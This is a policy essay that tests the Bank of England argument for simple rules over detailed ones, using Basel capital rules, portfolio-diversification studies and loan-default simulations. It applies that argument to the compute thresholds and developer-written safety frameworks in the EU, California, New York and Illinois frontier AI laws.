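# Simple or detailed rules for frontier AI: testing the argument from bank regulation

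## The banking argument and its counterpart in AI law

Legislators who write laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have to decide how finely a rule should distinguish one model from another. A simple, or blunt, rule uses one or a few easily measured quantities and ignores other available information. A detailed rule adjusts its requirements to many measured or modelled features of the thing regulated. For more than a decade before the financial crisis of 2008, bank regulators acted on the assumption that detailed rules must work better because they use more of what the regulator knows. Economists at the Bank of England then argued that this assumption was wrong, and that a regulator with little knowledge may do better by ignoring some of it.

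The argument has obvious appeal for AI because the technology is young and changes quickly. Whether it applies to AI depends on its assumptions and on what the AI laws contain.

### From 30 pages to 347

A bank pays for its assets (loans, bonds and other securities) partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with its owners' money, which regulators call capital. When the assets lose value, the capital absorbs the loss first. A bank whose losses exceed its capital is insolvent. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, but people have long disagreed about how to calculate it.

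The Basel Accord of 1988, now called Basel I, was the first international agreement on minimum capital for banks. It sorted assets into broad classes and gave each class one of five risk weights from zero to 100%. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Haldane and Madouros (2012) said that the agreement was 30 pages long and that a banker could do the sums with pad and pen. But the classes were coarse, and banks learned to exploit them. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against swings in market prices. Basel II, a 347-page agreement reached in 2004, also let them model credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, and offered lower capital requirements to encourage them to build the models.

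Complexity grew more than the page count shows. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations for a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million. Its loan models alone might contain thousands of estimated quantities, perhaps tens of thousands. Banks typically estimated these from 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, and market-risk models often used less than five years. The financial crisis began almost as soon as Basel II was finished, and Basel III, written in response to the crisis, totalled 616 pages by 2010.

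Haldane and Madouros thought this was the wrong direction. Their title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without using wind speed or Newtonian mechanics. They wanted regulators to take banks' internal models out of the rules, rely on fewer and more experienced supervisors, and make a plain ratio of capital to assets more prominent in the rules. Part of their case was statistical evidence that, among the world's largest banks, the plain ratio had predicted failures better than the more complex one.

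Advocates of simple rules got some of what they asked for. Basel III introduced a simple minimum leverage ratio of 3%, and the final version of 2017 added floors under the results of banks' internal models. Maurizio Trapanese, an economist at the Bank of Italy, describes that final package as far from simple, though with comparatively simple backstops. Bank regulation therefore uses simple rules to back up detailed ones, which shows that the two can be combined.

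### Two banks, two rankings

The plain ratio is the leverage ratio: a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with every asset counted equally. The elaborate one is the risk-weighted capital ratio, which divides the same capital by the bank's assets after multiplying each of them by a weight for its estimated risk. With K for capital, A for the value of each asset and w for its weight:

leverage ratio = K / (sum of all A)

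risk-weighted capital ratio = K / (sum of all w × A)

The two can disagree completely about the same pair of banks.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | 3 | 8 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 20 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 15% | 8% |
| Leverage ratio | 3% | 8% |

Bank A might hold 80 in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and 20 in company loans with a risk weight of 100%, while bank B holds only company loans. Bank A then looks almost twice as strong as bank B on the risk-weighted ratio but less than half as strong on the leverage ratio.

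Which ranking is right depends on the weights. If the bonds cannot lose value, bank A can fail only through losses on its 20 of loans, which would have to lose 15% of their value, a comfortable margin. If the bonds can lose value, a fall of just over 3% across the whole balance sheet would make bank A fail, while bank B could survive more than twice that. The regulator does not have to be wildly wrong about the weights for the ranking to flip. The average weight on bank A's assets is 20%, and if the correct figure were above 37.5%, bank A would rank below bank B on the risk-weighted ratio too (3 divided by 37.5 is 8%).

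The two minimums also affect banks' incentives. Under a minimum risk-weighted ratio of 8%, bank A needs capital of only 1.6, so it could pay out nearly half of what it has and still comply. A leverage minimum prevents that, but it requires the same capital against every asset, which gives banks a reason to swap safe bonds for risky loans that pay more. If many banks do this, the leverage ratio becomes a worse indicator of which of them are in danger. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are regulated or rewarded by it. Haldane and Madouros concede the point, and therefore propose putting the two ratios on a more equal footing instead of abolishing one.

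### The conditions

The arithmetic rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between *risk*, where the probabilities of outcomes are known, as in roulette, and *Knightian uncertainty*, where they are not. A regulator facing risk should use all available information, because the probabilities determine how much weight each piece deserves. A regulator facing uncertainty has to estimate those weights, and a rule with badly estimated weights can do worse than a rule with none. Haldane and Madouros cite an earlier example of this reasoning from Milton Friedman, who wanted central banks to expand the money supply by a fixed percentage because he thought they knew too little to do anything more sophisticated.

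Uncertainty is a broad word, and three more definite conditions do most of the work in the argument.

One is that data are scarce. A detailed rule has many weights to estimate, and with few observations the estimates reflect chance features of the sample. The rule then fits past cases closely but predicts new ones badly, which is called overfitting. Statisticians divide prediction error into bias, which comes from leaving out things that matter, and variance, which comes from fitting a rule to too few observations. A detailed rule usually has less bias than a simple one but more variance, so a shortage of data favours the simple rule.

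Another is that the causes are poorly understood. Someone who knows the mechanism can do without a long record. An engineer, for example, can set a bridge's load limit from the strength of steel without a sample of collapsed bridges, but nobody has an equally good theory of banking crises.

The last is that the system undergoes regime shifts, changes in how it works that make previously measured relationships unreliable, however long the record. Trapanese writes that when banks change their structure and business over time, models built on past data may stop being a usable guide to present risks.

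The evidence favours simple rules only in some conditions. *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a later Bank of England paper by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), found that simple methods can sometimes outperform complex ones in setting capital requirements, especially where data are limited or the risks are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Trapanese likewise describes a trade-off. Simple rules are transparent and harder to game but may fail to measure the risk, while complex rules follow the risk more closely as long as the model behind them works.

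A fourth condition, usually left unstated, is that the crude measure must bear some relation to the harm. The dog's rule works because holding the angle steady brings the dog to where the frisbee lands. A rule based only on the frisbee's colour would be just as simple but wouldn't help the dog catch it. Haldane and Madouros come closest to stating this condition when they acknowledge that simple rules depend heavily on the judgement of whoever chooses them, and that this judgement comes from experience.

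In banking, the fourth condition is met almost automatically. The leverage ratio is the share of its assets that a bank can lose before it becomes insolvent, so it is connected with failure by accounting. In AI, the obvious candidate for a crude measure is the amount of computation that went into a model, and whether that amount correlates with danger is an empirical question. This is a problem for the argument, because scarce data and obscure causes also make it hard to check whether a crude measure is any good. The first three conditions count against detailed rules in general, but they do not show which simple rule is right.

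### What "outperform" can mean

People who say that one rule outperforms another may be making any of three claims.

The claim may be about prediction, which is measured by two numbers. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the rule flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Both matter, because a rule that flags everything has a perfect hit rate but also flags every safe case.

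The claim may instead be that the rule prevents more harm once it is in force. Good prediction does not guarantee this, because firms respond to the rule. A ratio that separated weak banks from strong ones when few regulators enforced it may do so poorly once every bank must meet it. Haldane and Madouros raise this possibility about American banks, which already faced a leverage requirement before the crisis and may have bought riskier assets as a result. Testing whether a rule prevents harm would require comparing places or periods with different rules, and such comparisons are much harder to find than a list of failed banks and their ratios.

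Finally, the claim may be that simple rules give the same protection for less money. Haldane and Madouros cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that Basel III would require up to 200 full-time jobs at a midsize European bank, which they scale up to more than 70,000 across Europe. If a blunt rule protects equally well with a tenth of the staff, it is better on cost even if it predicts no more accurately. The scaling is rough, and the dispute is about whether simple rules do protect as well, so figures like these show that detailed rules are expensive but not that the money is wasted.

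### The AI laws in December 2026

An AI law of this kind has a trigger, which determines who the law covers, and a duty, which is what the covered party must do. The two can differ in how detailed they are.

The trigger legislators have mostly settled on is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply or a model is presumed risky. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. The detailed alternative is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do in a domain such as cyber attack or biology. An evaluation requires a model to test, whereas developers can plan and count compute before the model exists.

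The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Three American states have followed: California with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Simple presumption at 10^25 FLOP, with detailed criteria behind it | Detailed | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
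| California SB 53 | Simple: 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Mostly detailed, with the developer filling in the detail | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Simple: as in California | As in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Simple: as in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

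Of the four triggers, the European one most mixes a simple threshold with case-by-case judgment. Under the text adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. The duties are detailed. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can show that it complies. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to write a risk framework, define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and report on each model against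 those levels.

California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. California's followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the successor a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test of $500 million a year. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July, also adopted most of California's scheme, as the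 law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

Under the New York text, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it takes more bookkeeping than a single number suggests. Frontier developers of any size have fairly simple duties: publish a short report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses), report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The compute threshold is a proxy for several different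 dangers, since the incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The duties in New York's amended act become detailed for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These large developers must each publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. But the act lets the developer decide nearly all of the framework's content. The act takes up nine printed pages, less than a third of the length of Basel I, because the companies write the detail in their own documents. The state can fine a large developer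 for departing from its own framework, but the act sets no minimum level of safety and does not forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a check on this. As engrossed, the bill requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Because the auditor compares a company's conduct with its own written framework, the audit would catch a company that skipped its own tests, but one that wrote weak tests and ran them faithfully could pass.

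Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that might change this, again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its original wording would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released an outline on November 19 that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, though the full text had not appeared.

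These laws combine features of simple and detailed bank regulation. Like the leverage ratio, the compute threshold is a single quantity that doesn't distinguish between unlike things. But the leverage ratio also sets the minimum capital a bank must hold, while a compute threshold only determines which firms have other duties. Those duties look more like Basel II, where the regulated firm models its own risk and the regulator holds the firm to that model. Haldane and Madouros called the banking regime of that period "self-calibrating". However, Basel II used the banks' models to set a binding capital minimum, and the state laws have no equivalent number. The simple duties that Haldane and Madouros favoured, such as size limits for banks and a forced separation of commercial from investment banking, would correspond to something like a cap on training compute, which none of the four laws contains.

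The banking argument therefore applies most directly to the trigger, where its unstated fourth condition matters most. California's legislators had doubts about that condition themselves, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. If they are right, the compute threshold will miss dangerous models even if developers count the operations accurately.

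## Theory and simulation: when ignoring information improves a rule

A compute threshold that misses some dangerous models could still be the best rule available if every more detailed rule would make worse mistakes. Statistical theory gives conditions for this. Economists have also tested the idea in simulations, where the researcher sets the true process and can therefore measure each rule's errors against it.

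### Thirty days of London weather

Suppose a regulator could fit the same kind of rule again and again, each time to a fresh sample of past cases. The samples would differ by chance, so the fitted rules would differ too. Bias is the gap between the average of all these rules and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual rules and their own average. Noise is whatever no rule could predict, such as measurement error. Aikman and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

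prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A real regulator has one sample and fits one rule to it. Bias may show up as a poor fit to that sample, but variance doesn't, because it is how much the rule would change if it were fitted to other samples. An overfitted rule can therefore look excellent to the people who built it.

Aikman and his co-authors borrow an example from Gigerenzer and Brighton, two researchers on decision-making. Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's mean daily temperatures in 2000 and treated a smooth curve, a polynomial of degree 3, as the true pattern over the year. They drew samples of 30 noisy observations around this curve, fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 10 to each sample, and checked how well each fitted curve predicted the whole year. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree adds one coefficient and lets the curve bend once more.

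The high-degree curves fitted the 30 observations best, but degree 3 predicted best. Degrees 1 and 2 had too much bias (a straight line can't rise into summer and fall again), and from degree 4 upwards variance increased the error. Degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though degree 2 has the wrong shape and degree 10 can reproduce the true curve exactly if its seven extra coefficients are zero. With 30 noisy observations, those coefficients never come out as zero.

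The example doesn't support a general preference for simplicity, because the straight line was the simplest model and did worse than the cubic, which was the true function.

### The break-even sample size

How much data does a detailed rule need before it catches up? Suppose there are n past cases, and the outcome of each varies around its true value with noise variance σ². When a statistician fits a rule by least squares, each estimated parameter adds σ²/n to the variance of its predictions, on average over the cases. A detailed rule with p parameters and no bias therefore has an error of pσ²/n on top of the noise. A simple rule with one parameter has an error of σ²/n, plus its squared bias b². The noise is the same for both and drops out, so the simple rule wins when

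b² + σ²/n < pσ²/n

which rearranges to

n < (p − 1)σ²/b²

Suppose the detailed rule has ten parameters, the noise has a variance of 1, and the simple rule has a squared bias of 0.04, so it is typically off by 0.2, or a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The two rules break even at 9/0.04, or 225 cases. With 100 cases, the squared error on top of the noise is 0.05 for the simple rule and 0.10 for the detailed rule. With 1,000 cases, it is 0.041 for the simple rule and 0.010 for the detailed rule. More cases would barely improve the simple rule after that, because nearly all of its remaining error is bias.

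The break-even point moves a great deal with both the bias and the number of parameters (the noise variance is again 1):

| Parameters in the detailed rule | Simple rule off by 0.1 | Off by 0.2 | Off by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 225 | 36 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 2,475 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | 24,975 | 3,996 |

Banks under Basel II estimated thousands of parameters, so the bottom row applies to them. The columns matter as much as the rows. Because the formula squares the bias, a simple rule with twice the bias loses its advantage with a quarter of the data. If a crude measure has little to do with the harm, its bias is large and even a small sample can favour the detailed rule. The b² term represents a condition that advocates of simple rules usually leave unstated, which is that the crude measure must bear some relation to the harm.

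A regulator can't easily find out b², either. In the example with 225 cases, a conventional significance test at the 5% level would detect the simple rule's bias only about half the time. So around the point where the detailed rule becomes better, the regulator can't reliably tell from the data that it has.

For an AI law, a case would be a model known to be harmful or harmless, p would be the number of features that the rule weighs, and b² would be the danger that training compute fails to capture. The formula treats every case as equally informative, but when the outcome is a rare yes or no, most of the information comes from the few cases where the answer is yes. A thousand harmless models and three harmful ones therefore provide much less information than the formula assumes for 1,003 cases. The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. After a regime shift, the old cases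 mislead, and the detailed rule, which seemed unbiased, becomes biased too.

### Equal weights and the 250 years

The best-known evidence that these effects are large comes from investment. An investor who follows the 1/N rule divides money equally among N assets. The rule ignores all data on past returns, so it has bias but no variance. The sophisticated alternative is the mean-variance method of the economist Harry Markowitz, which finds the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. It requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much each return fluctuates, and how each pair of returns moves together, a total of 350 estimates for 25 assets.

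In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal weighting with 14 models of this family on seven datasets. No model consistently beat equal weighting on new data, by measures that included the Sharpe ratio (an investment's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return). Using figures typical of American shares, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that an optimised portfolio of 25 assets would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal weighting, and one of 50 assets about 6,000 months.

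Haldane and Madouros used this number to argue that if a model of asset prices needs 250 years of data to beat a simple one, it is hard to imagine how much data would justify the millions of parameters in a large bank's risk models.

The 250 years are less general than that argument requires. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived the figure theoretically. Call the best attainable monthly Sharpe ratio SR, the fraction of it that equal weighting achieves δ, and the number of months T. In large samples, equal weighting beats the ordinary estimated portfolio when

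N/T > (1 − δ²) / (1 + δ²/SR²)

Yuan and Zhou assume a best Sharpe ratio of 0.5 a year, close to that of the S&P 500, and suppose that equal weighting achieves 85% of it. N/T then has to fall below 0.78% before optimisation does better, which for 25 assets means more than 3,205 months, or about 267 years. This famous number is large mainly because equal weighting is assumed to be close to the best possible. The same formula gives over 900 years if equal weighting achieves 95% of the best ratio, about 100 years at 70%, and about 36 years at 50%.

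Yuan and Zhou prove that equal weighting becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, however much data there is, if one common factor drives all the returns and the assets' separate risks cancel out in a large portfolio. The equally weighted portfolio then converges on that factor, so in the limit optimisation cannot improve on it. The proof fails if there are several factors, and Yuan and Zhou doubt that the one-factor assumption holds perfectly even for the S&P 500. For AI, the corresponding question is whether one underlying quantity drives a model's abilities in cyber attack, biology and the other fields that worry legislators. If it does, a single crude measure could work almost as well as a more detailed one.

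Other economists object that the comparison was unfair to optimisation. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the short rolling samples that earlier researchers used to estimate expected returns. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, gives the most telling example of this problem. In February 2009 the S&P 500's return over the previous 60 months was −5.66%, while a major bond index had returned about 3%. An optimiser given these figures would assume that shares are riskier than bonds and also return less, which no sensible investor believes. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or even made-up but plausible expectations, the optimised portfolios usually performed better. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) also found that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially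 from the mean-variance method.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington still defend optimization. In *In Defense of Optimization* (2025), published by State Street, the investment firm where two of them work, they object that the 1/N rule treats all information about returns and risks as worthless. This is a good objection to the strongest reading of the 1/N results, that detailed methods are hopeless without centuries of data. But the investor in their examples can manage with little data because he already knows roughly what shares and bonds ought to return. A regulator of AI could do the same only with comparable knowledge of what makes a model dangerous. The objection therefore shifts the argument from how much data there is to how well regulators understand causes.

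Later data have not settled the matter. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison on six datasets running to 2023. More strategies beat equal weighting than before, but none did so on every dataset and measure, even with longer estimation periods. Collins, who used to retell the 1/N story as proof that simple rules work, read the later papers and decided to stop citing the claim about centuries of data as established. He also noted that many reports of optimisation beating equal weighting may come from data snooping, where researchers try many methods on the same historical record and publish the ones that happened to work.

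### When the true model loses

An optimiser may do badly because its inventor misunderstood the market. Haldane and Madouros ruled out that explanation with a simulation in which one of the competing models was exactly right.

Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a GARCH process, a standard description of markets in which turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. The two numbers in a GARCH model's name are how many past days of price shocks and of volatility it uses in its forecast. The true process was GARCH(3,3), which has seven parameters and roughly matches daily American share returns over about 80 years, although it produces too few extreme days. Simulated investors who didn't know the true process forecast volatility with models ranging from GARCH(1,1), which has three parameters, to GARCH(5,5), which has eleven. Haldane and Madouros ran this on 100,000 random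 series, with samples of 20 to 250,000 days.

With less than about two years of data, the simplest model forecast better than the true one. The true model outperformed a much simpler one only with more than 100,000 days (400 years) of data, and the difference became material only at around 250,000 days (1,000 years).

The simple model and the true model performed similarly for most of the stretch between two years and 400, because GARCH(1,1) is a good approximation to GARCH(3,3). This means b² in the break-even formula was tiny. The simulation shows the surprising result that a correct model can lose to a good approximation, but it does not show a regulator how to find a good approximation.

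Haldane and Madouros also tested the methods on real prices. Using monthly data going back to 1890, they forecast value at risk for a portfolio of three commodities, defined as the loss it should exceed in only 5% of periods. They then counted how often actual losses between 1970 and 2010 exceeded the forecasts. Simple moving averages clearly beat a GARCH model when both used 20 to 30 years of data, and were at least as good with 75 years. In a second test, on portfolios drawn from 200 shares, the simple and complex methods performed similarly for two or three shares, but the simple method did better than the complex one as the portfolios grew towards a hundred. Each added share means more relationships to estimate from the same years of data. However, the forecasts in this test covered only 2005 to 2012, a period that included one enormous crisis.

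### Between simple and detailed

Statisticians usually use regularisation, which means fitting a detailed model with a penalty that pulls its estimates towards zero or some other simple default. This is a middle course between the two options considered so far, ignoring information and using all of it at face value.

The earlier example shows how much this can help. Suppose that the detailed rule contains the simple one as a special case, and that the regulator starts from the simple rule and applies only a fraction s of the adjustments that the detailed rule would make. The error on top of the noise is then

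σ²/n + (1 − s)²b² + s²(p − 1)σ²/n

With 225 cases, the simple and detailed rules both have an error of 0.044. A compromise that applies half of each adjustment reduces the error to 0.024.

With very little data, a compromise between the two rules barely improves on the simple one. If the regulator has only 25 cases, the simple rule's error is 0.08 and the detailed rule's is 0.40. The best possible compromise applies a tenth of each adjustment and has an error of 0.076. A well-regularised detailed rule is then almost the same as the simple rule but requires more paperwork. The best fraction also depends on b², which the regulator doesn't know and has to estimate from the same 25 cases.

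Gelmini and Uberti included several regularised strategies in their comparison, and these helped in some cases. On a dataset of ten American industries and the overall market, equal weighting had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.22 and the unrestricted optimiser only 0.06. Barring short selling (betting that a price will fall), which keeps the optimiser from taking extreme positions, raised its ratio to 0.14. A version that also ignored expected returns and only minimised risk reached 0.24, but its difference from equal weighting was not statistically significant. On another dataset, the unrestricted optimiser beat equal weighting by 0.42 to 0.19.

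Researchers have recently disputed whether extra parameters are a problem at all. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou expanded 15 economic variables into as many as 12,000 artificial predictors and used them to forecast the American stock market, estimating the model from only twelve months of data at a time. The break-even formula would predict very poor forecasts. But with a penalty on large coefficients, their forecasts became more useful as they added predictors. When a model has far more parameters than observations, countless sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and the penalty selects a set with small coefficients. Adding predictors allows even smaller coefficients, which can reduce the variance.

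In his reply, *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Stefan Nagel explains the success differently. He showed that with so many predictors and so few months, the forecast reduces to a weighted average of the twelve returns in the sample, with more weight on months that resemble the present. Economic variables change slowly, so those are mostly the latest months. The giant model was therefore following a momentum strategy, betting that recent gains would continue, and holding smaller positions when markets were volatile. That strategy happened to do well in the historical data. When Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which gains tend to reverse, it produced the same momentum strategy and performed badly.

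Nagel's critique seems to mean that this particular model learned very little from its twelve months of data. It does not refute the mathematical point, which limits the break-even formula to rules fitted without a penalty. Counting a regularised rule's parameters is not enough to show that it overfits. But the dispute offers little support for fitting a detailed rule to a dozen observations, because the best-known example turned out to work like a simple rule.

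### Three capital rules and a simulated bank

In the simulation closest to actual regulation, Aikman and colleagues applied three capital rules to the same corporate loans. Basel I required £8 of capital for every £100 lent to any company. Under Basel II's standardised approach, the amount depended on an outside agency's rating of the borrower and ranged from £1.60 for the safest borrowers to £12 for those rated below BB−. Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, the bank itself estimated how likely borrowers of each grade were to default, and a formula turned the estimate into an amount of capital meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

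The losses came from Moody's records of annual default rates on corporate bonds between 1920 and 2011, in which long quiet periods alternate with clusters of defaults. Aikman and his co-authors cut the record into overlapping ten-year blocks, so that bad years stayed together and defaults still rose across different grades at the same time. They then joined randomly chosen blocks into 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. The mix of loans was based on those of four big British banks in 2012. Each year the simulated bank estimated its default probabilities from the previous five years, the minimum period that Basel II allowed.

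They judged the rules by five criteria. The violation rate is how often losses exceeded capital, and cumulative excess loss is the total amount by which they did. Excess capital is the average capital left after losses, which matters if capital is expensive. Capital variability is how much the requirement fluctuated, and clustering is whether a violation in one year made another more likely in the next. Higher values are worse on all five. Loan grades run from AAA, the safest, to CCC-C.

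| Loans | Rule | Violation rate | Cumulative excess loss | Excess capital | Capital variability | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | Internal model | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Whole portfolio | Basel I | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | n/a | 0.00 |
| Whole portfolio | Standardised | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | n/a | 0.00 |
| B | Internal model | 0.019 | 0.362 | 0.101 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
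| B | Basel I | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.06 | n/a | 0.11 |
| B | Standardised | 0 | 0 | 0.104 | n/a | n/a |
| CCC-C | Internal model | 0.064 | 5.239 | 0.166 | 0.441 | 0.882 |
| CCC-C | Basel I | 0.30 | 24.07 | 0.06 | n/a | 2.11 |
| CCC-C | Standardised | 0.187 | 14.33 | 0.088 | n/a | 1.993 |

On the whole portfolio, losses exceeded the internal model's capital in one year out of a hundred, ten times as often as the formula is designed to allow. They never exceeded the capital that either simple rule required. After five calm years, the last crisis drops out of the data used for the estimates, so the estimated default probabilities fall and the bank reduces its capital before the next crisis. The requirement rises sharply only afterwards. On B-rated loans, the bank with the internal model held more capital on average than Basel I required, but its losses still exceeded its capital about 50% more often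 than under Basel I, because it held too little capital going into crises and more after them.

The simple rules' advantage on the whole portfolio did not come only from demanding more capital. Aikman and his co-authors rescaled the standardised weights so that each grade carried the same average capital as under the internal model, and the fixed weights still did better. But they based the rescaled weights on averages over the entire simulation, which no real regulator would have. The check therefore shows that a constant requirement at the right level beats a fluctuating one, but not how a regulator could find that level.

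The internal model also needed much less data than the centuries required in the investment studies. With about 20 years of history, it met its target of one violation in a thousand years. This result may overstate the model's performance, because every artificial history consists of the same 92 years in a different order. The simulated bank therefore never faces conditions without precedent in the record, and a longer memory nearly always helps. Aikman and his co-authors warn that it might not help in an economy with structural breaks.

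They attribute much of the internal model's poor performance to fat tails. In a separate test with an artificial process, they made extreme years more common while holding the mean and variance of defaults constant, and model-based rules tended to perform worse. The results for real loan grades fit this explanation less well. A-rated loans had the fattest tail, but the internal model's violation rate on them was only 0.4%, its lowest for any reported grade.

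### The riskiest loans

The ranking reverses on CCC-C loans. Losses exceeded capital in 6.4% of years under the internal model, against 18.7% under the standardised approach and 30% under Basel I, and total excess losses under Basel I were more than four times as large as under the internal model. Basel I's flat £8 is far too little for loans that default this often. The internal model did better because it required two to three times as much capital as the simple rules.

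The break-even formula predicts this result, because the flat rule's bias is very large for CCC-C loans and these loans default often enough that even five years of data are informative. The numbers the Basel Committee chose also contributed to the failure. A simple table with a much higher figure for CCC-C loans would have avoided many of the violations, but it would still have needed to separate those loans from the rest, which Basel I's single class for companies did not do.

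The problem does not show in the whole-portfolio results because grades from AA to B made up roughly 98% of the big British banks' corporate lending, and because a bank can cover losses on its worst loans with capital it holds against the others. In AI, a hundred harmless models do not offset one that helps somebody build a biological weapon. For a law about catastrophic harm, the CCC-C rows are in this respect a better comparison than the whole portfolio, and in those rows the detailed rule does much better than the simple one.

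However, catastrophic harm from AI also differs from CCC-C loans in how much evidence is available. Those loans are dangerous and default often, so banks quickly collect data about them. Catastrophic harm from AI would be extremely damaging and, one hopes, very rare. A flat rule's mistakes would therefore be very harmful, but regulators would lack the kind of data that made the internal model accurate.

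### A floor under the model

All the results above leave out a safeguard in Basel II. Banks could not enter a default probability below 0.03% into the formula, however few defaults there had been recently. Aikman and his co-authors first removed this floor to study the model alone. When they put it back, the model performed much better on loans rated BB and above.

They then tried a floor for every grade, set at half of that grade's historical default probability. Violations on all loans from AA to B disappeared, generally with less capital than the standardised approach required. On CCC-C loans, the number and size of violations fell by about a third, which would bring the violation rate from 6.4% to a little over 4%. This one addition to the rule fixed most of the model's problems because it limits the estimates in only one direction. The model can still raise the requirement for loans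 that look risky, but a few lucky years can no longer reduce it to almost nothing.

Aikman and colleagues note in the 2021 journal version that the risk weights on some European banks' mortgages had fallen as low as 5%, and that regulators in Sweden and Norway introduced floors of 25% and 35%. Haldane and Madouros, who wanted internal models out of the rules altogether, were less satisfied with floors because they leave the complicated models in place. Their complaint is fair on cost and transparency, but in the loan simulation, at least on the ordinary grades, the standardised approach needed more capital to match the protection given by the model with a floor.

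The floor also requires data. Half of the historical default rate has to be calculated from a long record, and Moody's had 92 years of defaults. For AI, legislators would have to set a floor largely by judgement. It might be a minimum set of tests or security measures that applies even when a developer's own evaluations are reassuring. The frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require have no such minimum.

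### Nobody in the simulation reacts

The simulated bank never changes its loans in response to the rules. Aikman and his co-authors acknowledge that they left out such responses, which could make the results less reliable for either kind of rule. Basel I's flat £8 gives banks the same incentive as the leverage ratio to buy riskier assets, here the loans for which £8 is too little. Under the internal model, a bank has a reason to choose the estimation method that produces the lowest default probabilities. The simulation doesn't show which effect would be larger.

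A developer under a compute threshold has similar options. It can train a model just below the threshold, or try to get more capability from the same compute. Under a rule based on evaluations, it can train the model to do well on the tests. A simulation could include this behaviour, but the programmer would have to decide how strongly firms respond, and that assumption might determine which rule performs best.

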